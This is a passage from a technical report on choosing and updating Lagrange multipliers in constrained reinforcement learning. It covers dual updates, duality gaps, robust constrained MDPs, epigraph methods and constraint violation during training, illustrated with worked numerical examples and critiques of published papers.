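She can shorten the search further by choosing as the next λ the value at which the policies at the two ends tie, instead of the midpoint. A and D, the winners at 0 and 6, tie at 1.125, where the solver finds a better policy, C. A and C tie at 6/7, where the solver finds nothing better than either. The search is then complete and exact after four solves.

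With neural networks, each solve is a training run. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven runs to find, by bisection, a multiplier that kept about 50% of their network's parameters. Two runs bracketed the target, keeping 25% and 85% of the parameters, and five more got within one percentage point of it.

Training runs also vary, so a run at some midpoint may fail when the true best policy would have passed. Bisection then permanently discards the half that contains λ*. A higher λ is guaranteed to give more protection only when the solutions are exact. In two of Kwon and colleagues' environments, the share of episodes over budget sometimes rose with the multiplier.

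### Updating the multiplier during training

The most common method trains a single policy and adjusts λ along the way with the dual update

λ ← max(0, λ − η(g − b)),

where η is the step size. Chow and Ghavamzadeh's version solved for the best policy before each change in λ. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy takes only a few gradient steps between changes, so g is the guarded return of a policy that is still catching up with the current λ.

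λ has to change more slowly than the policy, because the slope of the dual function at λ is g − b for the policy that is best at λ, and a policy trained for an older λ gives the wrong slope. Suppose training starts from A, which misses the threshold by 6, and the policy takes ten updates to respond to a change in λ. With η = 0.1, λ rises by 0.6 per update and keeps rising for ten updates after it passes the right value, so it overshoots by about 6. With η = 0.01, it overshoots by about 0.6. λ then falls more slowly than it rose, because D exceeds the threshold by only 2 and C by only 1.

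The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an algorithm with three step sizes: the largest for the critics (networks that predict future reward and cost), a smaller one for the policy, and the smallest for the multiplier. Each step size must shrink at a rate that meets the same two conditions as in Chow and Ghavamzadeh's method, and its ratio to the next larger one must shrink to zero. For example, steps of k^(−0.6), k^(−0.8) and k^(−1) at iteration k meet these requirements. At iteration 1,000, they are 0.016, 0.004 and 0.001. Under such conditions, the policy converges to a local optimum with probability one.

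In practice people often use a constant η, which doesn't satisfy the conditions. The documentation for OmniSafe, a widely used software library, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that the method is sensitive to both η and the starting value of λ. If either is too large, the return may be low, and if they are too small, the policy may break the constraint. Researchers have also changed the update itself to reduce its swings. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds terms from control engineering, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general controller that includes both earlier updates as special cases.

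### Adaptive against fixed multipliers

On their four tasks, Spoor and colleagues compared the dual update with the best fixed weight from the sweep. The dual update matched the fixed weight on Circle and Goal and earned a higher return on Button and Push, although the Push runs had not fully converged.

If the policy that maximises the Lagrangian at some fixed weight meets the threshold exactly, then by weak duality no permitted policy has a higher return, and an adaptive multiplier shouldn't be able to do better. So unless the adaptive runs' gain is noise or comes from small differences in cost, training at the fixed weight must have stopped short of the maximum. Spoor and colleagues point to differences in how training proceeded. The adaptive runs began with a multiplier of 0.001, learned to earn reward first and corrected their violations later, whereas the fixed-weight runs were cautious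 from the start. Changing the multiplier during training apparently helps the policy to learn, as well as helping to find the right weight.

They also tried one version of Stooke and colleagues' controller, with the derivative term switched off. After first reaching the limit, the controller violated it in a smaller share of training steps than the plain update did on Circle (17.3% against 44.7%) and Push (2.2% against 20.8%). Its share was slightly higher on Button, and on Goal it never reached the limit. Because they used a single setting for all four tasks, these results mainly show that the controller needs tuning too.

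*A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) found that fixed weights of 0.4 and 0.5 led to more frequent and larger violations than learned multipliers, even though those weights were close to the values its algorithm learned.

In Kwon and colleagues' comparison, the multiplier instead changes while the finished policy is in use. It starts at zero and changes after every episode according to that episode's cost, up to the cap from the sweep.

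| Environment | Cap | Fixed λ | Episodes over budget, fixed | Episodes over budget, adaptive | Return, fixed | Return, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DarkRoom (grid with hidden goal) | 1 | 0.3 | 19.0% | 18.0% | 0.831 | 0.832 |
| PointGoal (navigation) | 30 | 1 | 13.7% | 13.7% | 0.150 | 0.164 |
| CarGoal (navigation) | 10 | 0.3 | 18.7% | 16.4% | 0.484 | 0.461 |
| HalfCheetah (hidden speed limit) | 10 | 0.3 | 18.0% | 15.8% | 220.8 | 218.5 |
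| Ant (hidden speed limit) | 30 | 10 | 17.4% | 18.4% | 274.4 | 286.4 |

The differences are small, and some probably reflect the penalty's size rather than its adaptation. In PointGoal, CarGoal and HalfCheetah, the adaptive multiplier rose well above the fixed one. Kwon and colleagues note that they did not test a fixed weight equal to the adaptive multiplier's average, which would have separated the two effects.

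### Solving for the multiplier before training

If the objective includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy π_ref, the analyst can sometimes find the multiplier without training anything. Let the penalty be β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref, and consider a single decision in which action a has nominal reward f(a) and guarded reward g(a):

maximise E_π[f(a)] − β KL(π‖π_ref) subject to E_π[g(a)] ≥ b.

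For a given λ, define the policy

π_λ(a) = π_ref(a) × exp((f(a) + λg(a))/β) / Z(λ),

where Z(λ) is the average of exp((f(a) + λg(a))/β) over actions drawn from π_ref, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives

f(a) + λg(a) = β ln(π_λ(a)/π_ref(a)) + β ln Z(λ).

Putting this into the Lagrangian, E_π[f + λg] − β KL(π‖π_ref) − λb, turns it into

L(π, λ) = β ln Z(λ) − β KL(π‖π_λ) − λb.

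A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are the same. The best policy at λ is therefore π_λ and no other, and the dual function is

d(λ) = β ln Z(λ) − λb.

The dual function depends only on the multiplier λ. Its slope is E[g] − b, with the average taken under π_λ, and the slope changes with λ at the rate Var(g)/β, which is never negative. The analyst looks for the λ where the slope is zero, or uses λ = 0 if the slope there is already positive. Kwon and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their reweighted policy, where raising the multiplier lowers the expected predicted cost at a rate equal to the variance of that cost.

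If we treat the four policies as actions that π_ref chooses with probability ¼ each, and set β = 1 and b = 10, the slope is zero at λ* = 1.062. The best policy then chooses A 11.4% of the time, C 47.9%, D 6.9% and E 33.8%, for an average guarded return of 10 and a nominal return of 14.65. The penalty makes these probabilities change smoothly with λ, so λ* gives the right policy directly. Without the penalty, the best policy jumped from A to C at λ = 6/7, and E was never best. At β = 0.1, λ* is 0.882, already close to 6/7.

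Bisection suits this search because each evaluation only reweights stored numbers. Newton's method is riskier because it divides the slope by its rate of change, which can be small. At λ = 0, nearly all the probability is on A, so Var(g) is only 0.28 and the first step would move λ to about 21.

The KL penalty also helps with a problem in the earlier bound on the multiplier, where the baseline had no margin because the threshold b was its own guarded return. If π_ref is the baseline and g varies among the actions it takes, shifting some of its probability towards actions with higher g raises the average of g above b. A strictly feasible policy therefore exists, and λ* is finite.

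The method depends on a good estimate of Z(λ). If f + λg differs by 10 between two actions and β is 1, the better action gets about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times the weight of the other. A few rare actions can then dominate the estimate, and a smaller β makes this worse. The trained policy may also differ from π_λ, so the analyst still has to check its guarded return.

When decisions unfold over many steps, applying the formula to whole runs would require making lucky transitions more likely as well as good actions, but a policy controls only the actions. Kwon and colleagues instead apply the formula to one action at a time, using only the immediate cost. They point out that their result holds for a fixed history, so it doesn't guarantee that the cost of a whole episode will fall. In Ant, switching on the multiplier raised the average episode cost from 3.54 to 4.08.

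### A multiplier for each state

One multiplier enforces one requirement, typically on an average over all starting states. Suppose half of a site's users are regulars, half are newcomers, and the baseline gets 2 saves per user from both groups. A policy that gets 4 per regular and 1 per newcomer averages 2.5, so it meets the requirement. If the manager wants no group to do worse than under the baseline, she needs a separate requirement g(π, x) ≥ b(x) for each starting state x, each with its own multiplier λ(x). The newcomers' multiplier would rise until the policy served them as well as the baseline does, while the regulars' multiplier could stay at zero.

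With continuous states there are infinitely many multipliers, one for each state x, so researchers train a neural network to output λ(x). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that adding up the violations in all states and penalising the total with a single multiplier works badly, because the policy becomes too cautious in safe states and stays unsafe in dangerous ones.

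Raising the network's multiplier at a dangerous state also raises it at nearby safe states. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous state, further training can erase the multiplier there even though the danger remains. And a gradient step on the network's parameters doesn't change λ(x) by the amount that the dual update prescribes.

To address this last problem, they calculate a target value for the multiplier at each sampled state and fit the network to these targets by ordinary regression. Each target is the old multiplier plus a constant times the violation, or zero if that sum is negative. They also add a quadratic penalty on violations, and report better returns, better safety and steadier training than with earlier methods.

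Some researchers decide the network isn't worth the effort. *EigenSafe* (2025) derives a multiplier for every state and action but uses a single number in the program, because that number grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. For a manager comparing policies, one large multiplier is a crude substitute because it also rewards surplus guarded return from users who were never at risk.

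### Starting value, cap and scale

Most programs start λ at or near zero. Ramirez and colleagues defend this choice, arguing that zero assumes no trade-off in advance, whereas any other value is as arbitrary as a hand-set penalty, although later updates can correct it. But the policy then ignores the threshold at first. This is harmless in a simulator, but anyone training on live users would do better to start with a high λ and let it fall.

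A cap keeps λ from growing without limit when no policy can meet the threshold or an estimate is wrong. The earlier bound on λ* (6 in the four-policy example) is a safe cap, but it requires a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) set the cost limit at 0 instead of the usual 25, which leaves no policy any margin, and found that the Lagrangian methods it tested could no longer earn a reasonable reward. The paper attributes this to unstable training.

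A much larger cap is necessary if any reduction in cost is to take priority over any gain in reward. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives the condition

λ > R_max / [(1 − γ) × γ^T × H × P],

where R_max is the largest reward, γ the discount factor, T the number of steps before the cost arises, H the smallest non-zero difference between two costs, and P the smallest probability of reaching a state. With R_max = H = 1, γ = 0.99, T = 100 and P = 0.01, λ has to exceed about 27,000. A requirement to match a baseline doesn't call for this, since it gives no credit for protection beyond the threshold.

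Large multipliers also cause a numerical problem. At λ = 50, the guarded return is multiplied by 50 in the objective, so the policy's gradient steps may become far too large. Dividing the objective by 1 + λ, as before, avoids this. Dividing by max(λ, 1) instead leaves the objective unchanged until λ exceeds 1, then keeps the weight on g at 1 and shrinks the weight on f. At λ = 9, the first rule gives f and g weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and the second gives them weights of about 0.11 and 1.

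Neither rule changes which policy is best at a given λ, as long as it divides the whole objective. If the objective includes a KL penalty and the program divides only f + λg by 1 + λ, the penalty becomes 1 + λ times as strong relative to the returns. At λ = 9, a KL coefficient β of 0.1 acts like a β of 1, which keeps the policy closer to the reference when it most needs to change.

Rescaling does not correct for the units of f and g. Stooke and colleagues proposed a correction that makes training insensitive to the relative sizes of reward and cost. Spoor and colleagues did not use one and list this among the main limitations of their study, so some of the variation between tasks in the right weight may only reflect differences in scale.

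### Realised or predicted returns

The dual update needs a value for g, which a program can take from a critic's prediction or from the returns of completed runs. The critic is available at every step, but its errors then distort the multiplier as well as the policy, which already learns from the same predictions. If the threshold is 10 and the critic overestimates the guarded return by 1.5, the multiplier stops rising once the prediction reaches 10, when the true return is only 8.5.

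*Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation* (2022) reports that this bias prevented its robots from learning safe policies, and that a standard correction didn't help. The program therefore updated λ from the actual cost of each training episode. In *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026), Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya similarly train the policy on a critic's estimate of the CVaR of costs, but update λ from the CVaR of the costs in a window of recent episodes.

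Realised returns are noisy and arrive only at the end of a run. A more serious problem arises when a manager wants to protect performance in the real system, because the analyst can observe returns only by deploying unfinished policies, which the manager has ruled out. The analyst then has to update λ from a predicted return or a pessimistic bound on it, and an error in that estimate shifts the threshold that the policy ends up meeting.

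### Setting a threshold or setting a weight

Ramirez and colleagues argue that a non-negotiable requirement should be enforced through a constraint with an adaptive multiplier rather than a fixed penalty. In a small experiment, they required a classifier to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest raised it to 75% or more. When they used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for the dual update, 15 reached the target. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate, against 74% for the penalised one that came closest to the target. Updating the multiplier added 5% to the training time in this experiment and under 2% in the sparse-network problem.

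The experiment shows that a step size can be much easier to choose than a weight, because a bad weight changes the answer, while a bad step size usually just delays it. The experiment probably overstates the effort saved. As Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge, a finer sweep between 1 and 2.15 might well have found a suitable weight, and bisection would take only a few more runs. A small classifier is also easier to train than a robot, and the evidence on robots from OmniSafe and from Spoor and colleagues is less encouraging.

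Ramirez and colleagues also accept that constrained training can oscillate or diverge, that a requirement met on training data may fail on new data, and that a modestly tuned penalty is often good enough. They reply that penalties have the same difficulties with noise and new data, and that a "good enough" result isn't the same as meeting a requirement.

All of this assumes that the requirement is non-negotiable, but a threshold set at the baseline's return usually isn't. The multiplier can then depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary number. In the four-policy example, moving the threshold from 10.9 to 11.1 raises the multiplier from 6/7 to 3, while a fixed weight of 1 selects C in both cases. If the manager can say roughly how much simulated return she would give up for a unit of real return, a fixed weight reflects her preferences better than the baseline's score does. It also keeps the objective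 the same from one release to the next.

A cap on the multiplier offers a compromise. If λ can range only from 0 to some maximum Λ, the lowest score that it can give a policy is

f(π) − Λ × max(0, b − g(π)).

Exceeding the threshold adds nothing to a policy's score, and each unit of shortfall subtracts Λ. Suppose the manager would give up at most 2 units of simulated return for a unit of real return, so the analyst sets the cap Λ to 2. With the threshold at 10, the cap has no effect, because λ* is 6/7. With the threshold at 12, meeting it requires D, which gives up 3 units of nominal return for the last unit of guarded return. C scores 14 − 2 = 12 and D scores 11, so the method chooses C and misses the threshold by 1. The analyst should therefore tell the manager about the cap.

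## Duality gaps, where no multiplier gives the constrained optimum

In the four-policy example with a threshold of 10, the best single policy that meets the threshold is E, with a nominal return of 14.5. The lowest value of the dual function is 14.857, so the duality gap is 0.357. Without randomisation, any λ ≥ 0 gives only A, C or D.

We can see why by plotting each policy as a point, with its guarded return g on the horizontal axis and its nominal return f on the vertical axis. Policies with the same value of f + λg lie on a straight line of slope −λ. Maximising the Lagrangian moves this line upwards until it touches the last point. That point is always on the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around the points. Between A and C this edge is a straight segment, and its height is 14.686 at E's guarded return of 10.2. E lies 0.186 below the segment,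 so the line never stops at E, whatever the value of λ.

The lowest dual value is the height of the edge at the threshold, so the gap varies with the threshold. At b = 11 the gap is zero, because C lies on the edge. At b = 4.1, policy A just misses the threshold, and the best permitted policy is still E, with 14.5. The height of the edge at b = 4.1 is 19.91, so the gap is 5.41.

### Why ordinary constrained problems have no gap

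The zero-gap theorem of Paternain and colleagues rests on the fact that, in a single system, an ordinary policy can match the returns of any mixture, so the attainable points have no dents. The proof uses the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each action a in each state x:

w(x, a) = (1 − γ) × Σₜ γᵗ × P(state x and action a at step t).

The expected return is the sum of w(x, a) × r(x, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1 − γ, so averaging two occupancy measures also averages their expected returns for any reward r. The averaged measure w is itself the occupancy measure of a policy, the one that takes action a in state x with probability w(x, a) divided by the total of w over all actions in x. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex. Paternain and colleagues take this fact from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar, and other researchers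 credit Eitan Altman's 1999 textbook on constrained Markov decision processes.

A two-state system from Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, makes this concrete. Each step in the state "home" earns 1 unit of nominal reward, and each step in the state "away" earns 1 unit of guarded reward. At home, the policy either stays or tries to leave. From away, the system always returns home. Every run starts at home, and the discount factor is 0.5. Suppose for now that attempts to leave always succeed. A policy that tries with probability q then earns

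f = 4/(2 + q) and g = 2q/(2 + q).

Always staying earns f = 2 and g = 0, while always leaving earns f = 4/3 and g = 2/3. Choosing between these two policies with a fair coin toss before each run earns f = 5/3 and g = 1/3 on average, the same as the ordinary policy with q = 0.4. This q is below 0.5 because the policy that always leaves spends a third of its discounted time away, so it makes fewer decisions at home than the policy that always stays. Setting q to 0.5 would earn f = 1.6 and g = 0.4, so averaging the action probabilities does not average the returns.

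The theorem depends on several premises:

- The analyst can use any policy, including randomised ones. Otherwise the policy with the averaged occupancy measure may not be available.
- Both returns come from the same system, so a policy has only one occupancy measure.
- Both returns are expected sums of rewards, which makes them linear in the occupancy measure.
- Rewards are bounded, so the sums are finite.
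- Some policy is strictly feasible.

A requirement to beat a baseline can break any of these except the fourth. Setting the threshold at the baseline's own return can easily leave no strictly feasible policy, a problem covered in an earlier section.

### Neural networks and deterministic policies

A neural network can't represent every policy, so its attainable points may have dents. Paternain and colleagues assume that the network can match the action probabilities of any policy in every state, to within a total error of ε. They then prove that the network's lowest dual value is below the true optimum f* by at most

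(R_f + λ_ε R_g) × ε/(1 − γ),

where R_f and R_g are the largest sizes of the nominal and guarded rewards, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier at a slightly higher threshold.

The multiplier appears in the bound because the threshold has to include a safety margin for the network's approximation error. Suppose we raise the threshold by the largest amount of guarded return that the approximation can lose, then use the network to approximate the best policy for the raised threshold. The resulting policy still meets the original threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the nominal return by at most λ_ε per unit of increase, and the approximation lowers it a little more. Since the network can represent a permitted policy with this return, its duality gap is also no larger than the bound.

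The printed formula is correct for returns multiplied by 1 − γ. The paper defines returns as plain discounted sums, for which the formula needs another factor of 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.001, rewards of at most 1 and λ_ε = 2, the printed bound is 0.3 and the corrected bound is 30. No policy can earn more than 100 in this setting. The corrected calculation also raises the threshold by 10. If no policy beats the baseline by that much on the guarded return, λ_ε is infinite and the bound is useless.

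Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that the networks people use often output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance. Such a network can't represent a policy that steers a robot left of an obstacle half the time and right of it the other half. In their 2019 experiment, an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge. Forcing the agent to treat neighbouring squares alike widened the duality gap, and with the coarsest grouping it never learned to reach the goal.

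Requiring policies to be deterministic is a more severe restriction. In the two-state system, a deterministic rule based on the state alone either always stays or always leaves. Only the rule that always leaves meets a threshold of 1/3, and it earns 4/3, while the lowest dual value is 5/3. A rule that also counts steps can close this gap by staying once and then leaving at every opportunity, which earns exactly 5/3 and meets the 1/3 threshold exactly.

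Continuous states can have the same effect. If the state includes the time to the microsecond, a deterministic rule can leave at some microseconds and stay at others, which substitutes for flipping a coin. In general, deterministic policies can do as well as randomised ones if every individual state has probability zero.

### Returns from different models

Now suppose that an attempt to leave home succeeds with a probability somewhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and let f and g both be worst-case returns. The worst case for f is 0.75, because the policy then spends more time away from home. The worst case for g is 0.25. The returns become

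f = 16/(8 + 3q) and g = 2q/(8 + q).

With a threshold of 1/9, the policy needs q = 8/17 (about 0.471) and earns f = 1.7. The coin toss between always staying and always leaving earns more, with f = 19/11 ≈ 1.727 and g = 1/9. These are the averages of always staying, which gives f = 2 and g = 0, and always leaving, which gives f = 16/11 and g = 2/9.

If the model were known, some value of q would match the coin toss on both returns. Here that value depends on the success rate. Matching the nominal return at a success rate of 0.75 takes q = 0.421, while matching the guarded return at 0.25 takes q = 0.471. A policy has only one q, so it can't match both. With q = 0.421, it has a nominal return of 1.727 but a guarded return of 0.1, below the threshold. Raising q to 0.471 meets the threshold but lowers the nominal return by 0.027. This loss is the duality gap, because the lowest dual value is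 also 1.727, at λ = 27/11.

The same gap appears without any uncertainty set. If the simulator's success rate is 0.75 and the real one is 0.25, then f and g are as above. So the manager's original problem, with f from the simulator and g from the real system, can have a duality gap even if the analyst knows both systems perfectly.

Ma and colleagues instead set the threshold to 1 and report a gap of 21/22, but no policy in their system has a guarded return above 2/9. Their formulas hold only for thresholds that some policy can reach. At a threshold of 1, the formulas give an optimum of 0.5, although every policy earns at least 1.45. The reported gap also has the wrong sign, because they define the gap as the optimum minus the lowest dual value. Weak duality never allows that difference to be positive, so any gap under their definition must be negative. Their theorem that a gap can exist is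 still correct, as the threshold of 1/9 shows.

A gap of 0.027 is only 1.6% of the optimum, and no other threshold makes it much larger in this system. The gap grows with the discount factor γ. With γ = 0.99 and a threshold halfway up the attainable range, the best single policy earns 75.2 and the gap is 3.5, or about 5%.

### When mixtures close the gap

The coin toss closed the gap in the two-state system, and randomizing over policies also works for worst-case expected returns in general. Suppose a mixture picks policy πᵢ with probability pᵢ. Its expected return in model M is the sum of pᵢ × ρ(πᵢ, M), which is linear in the probabilities. Its worst-case return is the minimum of these linear functions over all models, so it is concave. The mixture's worst-case return is therefore at least the average of its members' worst-case returns. If f is also linear or concave, finding the best probabilities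 is a convex problem, and the gap closes if some mixture is strictly feasible.

The mixture can even exceed the average, as the coin toss in the first section did. Allowing mixtures then raises both the lowest dual value and the optimum.

Finding the mixture can still be hard. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, point out that the standard method for worst-case problems can't maximise the Lagrangian even at a fixed λ, because the two returns may be lowest under different models.

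Averaging the action probabilities of the mixture's members gives a single policy, but that policy does not generally earn the average of their returns, as the two-state system with q = 0.5 showed. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*, found that three earlier papers had assumed it does. In a known model, the analyst can merge the mixture into one policy by averaging the occupancy measures instead. With several models, there may be no single policy that matches the mixture, in which case she has to store its members and draw one for each run.

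### When mixtures don't help

CVaR violates the third premise of the zero-gap theorem. It depends on the worst tenth of runs, and therefore on whether bad steps fall in the same run, but the occupancy measure shows only how often bad steps occur.

Mixing policies doesn't fix this. CVaR is the maximum, over a cut-off ν, of an expected value. For a fixed ν, that expected value is linear in the mixing probabilities, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. A mixture's CVaR is therefore at most the average of its members' CVaRs, and it can be much lower.

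Suppose g is the CVaR, the average guarded return over the worst tenth of runs, and each of the four policies earns its listed guarded return in every run. The listed values of g then stay the same. The mixture that solved the original problem follows A in one run out of seven and C in the rest. A accounts for about 14% of the runs, so the worst tenth are all runs of A, and the mixture's CVaR is 4, below the threshold of 10.

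The best permitted mixture now follows A with probability 0.3% and E otherwise, and earns 14.518. The dual function hasn't changed, because a convex function of the probabilities is highest when one policy has all the probability. Its lowest value is still 14.857, so mixing reduces the gap only from 0.357 to 0.339.

### What an average over the draw is worth

Even where mixing closes the gap, the guarantee holds only on average over the draw, so its value depends on the number of independent draws. With n draws from the mixture of A and C, the randomness of the draws alone gives the average guarded return a standard deviation of 2.45/√n. Over 10,000 draws that is about 0.02, so a company that draws a policy for each of 10,000 sessions will get very nearly the 10 it required. If it draws once and deploys the result for a year, it has a one in seven chance of a guarded return of 4 for that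 year.

The company may also care which users get A's bad sessions. Drawing a policy once per user gives the company the same average as drawing one for each session, but it leaves one user in seven with A permanently instead of spreading A's bad sessions over all users.

The manager also has to commit in advance to using whichever policy is drawn, because her own rule would reject A. If she rejected A every time, she would be left with C, which earns 14 and is worse than E. A hospital that let the draw stand would knowingly give one patient in seven a policy that does worse than current practice on the measure it wanted to protect. The mixture's nominal return is 0.357, or 2.5%, higher than E's, which would seldom justify that.

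An ordinary randomised policy is usually preferable to deciding a whole run with one draw when both give the same expected returns, as in a known model, because it spreads the randomness over many actions within each run.

### The epigraph form

An analyst who wants a single policy can avoid the gap by giving up the weighted sum. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues use the epigraph form, which turns the objective into a second constraint. In this report's notation, it asks for the largest number y such that some policy has f(π) ≥ y and g(π) ≥ b. For a given y, the algorithm maximises

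min{ f(π) − y, g(π) − b }.

The algorithm bisects on the return y instead of the multiplier. If the result is zero or more, some policy achieves y, and the algorithm tries a higher value. Otherwise, it tries a lower one.

In the four-policy example, the maximum score at y = 10 is 1, so 10 is achievable. At y = 15, E has the maximum score, −0.5, so 15 is not achievable. The search converges to 14.5, where E scores zero and every other policy scores below zero. The method can select E because policies with the same score lie on an L-shaped line in the plot of f against g, and the corner of the L fits into the dent.

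Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues also show that the Lagrangian can fail even when the gap is zero. With worst-case returns, its gradient adds a gradient from the worst model for f to one from the worst model for g. The two can cancel at a policy far from the best, and training then stops there. The researchers prove that for every discount factor γ there is a problem with two models in which some policy beats all its neighbours on the Lagrangian but falls short of the best policy by at least 3γ/(16(1 − γ)). With γ = 0.9, this lower bound is about 1.69, where no single return can exceed 10. For a suitable threshold, this happens even at the optimal multiplier.

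At each step, the epigraph method follows the gradient of whichever return is further below its target. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues concluded that the method could not get stuck, and claimed to have the first algorithm guaranteed to find a nearly optimal policy for robust constrained problems. An erratum now withdraws that guarantee because one step of the proof is false.

Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, show that the error can't be repaired in general. Their counterexample has three states, two actions and two models. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505, and another has 0.1. Gradient descent that starts at the worse policy stays near it, because every small change raises its worst-case cost. *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) had already proved that worst-case problems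 can have local optima that aren't global.

They also prove that, with any number of constraints allowed, deciding whether some policy meets all the constraints of a robust problem is NP-hard, even when the uncertainty set is defined separately for each state and action. With a single guarded return and such a set, one can easily answer the question by maximising the worst-case return and comparing it with b.

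Descent works better on ordinary constrained problems. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues prove that descent has no false optima if the transition probabilities are known and only the costs vary, provided that runs can start in every state. The epigraph method's inner problem has this form when f and g come from one known system. In that case, the method can find a single nearly optimal policy without a mixture.

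In the 2024 experiments, the epigraph method found permitted policies with low costs in all three settings: five random models, a continuous uncertainty set, and a known model. A Lagrangian method found no permitted policy with the continuous set, and averaging its policies failed with the five models. These problems had at most seven states, so the results are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Switching between the two returns

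Ma and colleagues' algorithm, Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), also works without a multiplier. It evaluates both worst-case returns at every step. If the guarded return is too low, it takes a step to raise it. If the guarded return is acceptable but the nominal return has fallen below the best recorded so far, it takes a step to raise the nominal return. If both are acceptable, it records the policy and its nominal return as the new level to beat. (The printed pseudo-code doesn't change the policy after recording it, so read literally it would record the same policy forever. The actual program presumably takes a further step.)

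After T steps, RRPO's expected shortfall from the best permitted policy is of order 1/√T plus a term proportional to c, the largest distance between two models in the uncertainty set. More training doesn't shrink the c term, and the guarded return may miss the threshold by a similar amount. Ma and colleagues added the c term after discussion during peer review exposed an error in the proof. They acknowledge that an algorithm trained on the simulator alone should have the same kind of bound, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer the robust method.

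The RRPO experiment used a grid where the agent trained on firm ground but might slip during the test. RRPO learned a longer, safer path, while CRPO, the non-robust algorithm it is based on, took the shortest one. This supports planning for slippery ground, but it doesn't show that avoiding multipliers helped, because the comparison didn't include a Lagrangian method.

The epigraph approach uses bisection, which is sensitive to errors in the estimated returns. Ganguly and colleagues' algorithm, RNPG, avoids bisection by minimising the larger of two numbers: the nominal cost divided by a large constant, and the amount by which the guarded cost exceeds its limit. Dividing by the constant makes the nominal cost so small that any sizeable violation of the limit takes priority. On four small problems, the epigraph method took 1.9 to 3.9 times as long as RNPG with a discount factor of 0.9, and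 2.8 to 6.0 times as long with 0.995.

RNPG's guarantees are less convincing. The stronger one, of a policy with no violation, assumes that the optimal policy satisfies every constraint with slack. Small changes to that policy would then still be permitted, so no nearby policy can have a higher nominal return. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues' results imply that, for the paper's uncertainty sets and if runs can start in every state, such a policy has the highest nominal return of all policies, which would make the constraints redundant. The weaker guarantee allows a small violation and does not need the assumption, but it is hard to reconcile with the later proof that such problems are NP-hard.

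Before switching to one of these methods, an analyst can use weak duality to check how much she could still gain. This check requires a true maximum of the Lagrangian. If training stopped at a false optimum, the computed dual value may be too low, which can make a large gap look small.

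## Constraint violation during training

The dual update raises λ only after a policy has missed the threshold, so a search that starts from a low λ must first produce some policies that miss it. In the four-policy example, the search keeps producing them forever, even with exactly known returns and an exact solver.

### A cycle that never ends

With a threshold of 10 and a step size of 0.1, each update adds 0.1 × (10 − g) to λ. Policy A, whose guarded return is 4, raises λ by 0.6, and C, whose guarded return is 11, lowers it by 0.1. Starting from λ = 0, the solver picks A twice and λ climbs to 1.2. Four rounds of C then bring it down to 0.8. That is below 6/7, where A and C tie, so the solver picks A again, and from here the same seven steps repeat:

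| λ | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | A | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Guarded return minus threshold | −6 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

Over one cycle, the guarded return averages 10 and the nominal return averages 14.857, so the cycle reproduces the optimal mixture without explicitly computing its probabilities. But one policy in seven misses the constraint by 6, and more training doesn't change that.

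A smaller step doesn't prevent violations either. With a step of 0.01, λ stays between 0.85 and 0.91, but policy A is still chosen every seventh round and still falls short of the requirement by 6. There are also more violations at the start, because λ takes 15 rounds of A to pass 6/7 instead of two. If the steps shrink towards zero, λ converges to 6/7, but the policies keep alternating.

### Signed and positive-part violation

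There are two ways to add up the violations of K successive policies:

signed violation = Σ (b − g(πₖ)),
positive-part violation = Σ max(0, b − g(πₖ)).

A surplus can cancel a shortfall in the signed violation but not in the positive-part violation. Each cycle of the example adds 6 − 6 × 1 = 0 to the signed total and 6 to the positive-part total. After 7,000 steps, the signed total is still small, while the positive-part total is about 6,000.

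The signed total is easy to bound. Each update makes the new λ at least the old λ plus η(b − g), where η is the step size. (It is larger only when the rule stops λ from going below zero.) Adding up K updates from a start at λ = 0 gives

signed violation ≤ (λ after K updates)/η.

If λ stays bounded, the average signed violation over K updates shrinks in proportion to 1/K. In the example, λ never exceeds 1.4, so the signed total never exceeds 14, and after 1,400 updates the average is at most 0.01. The proof uses only the total, so individual policies can still violate the constraint in any pattern that keeps the total within its bound.

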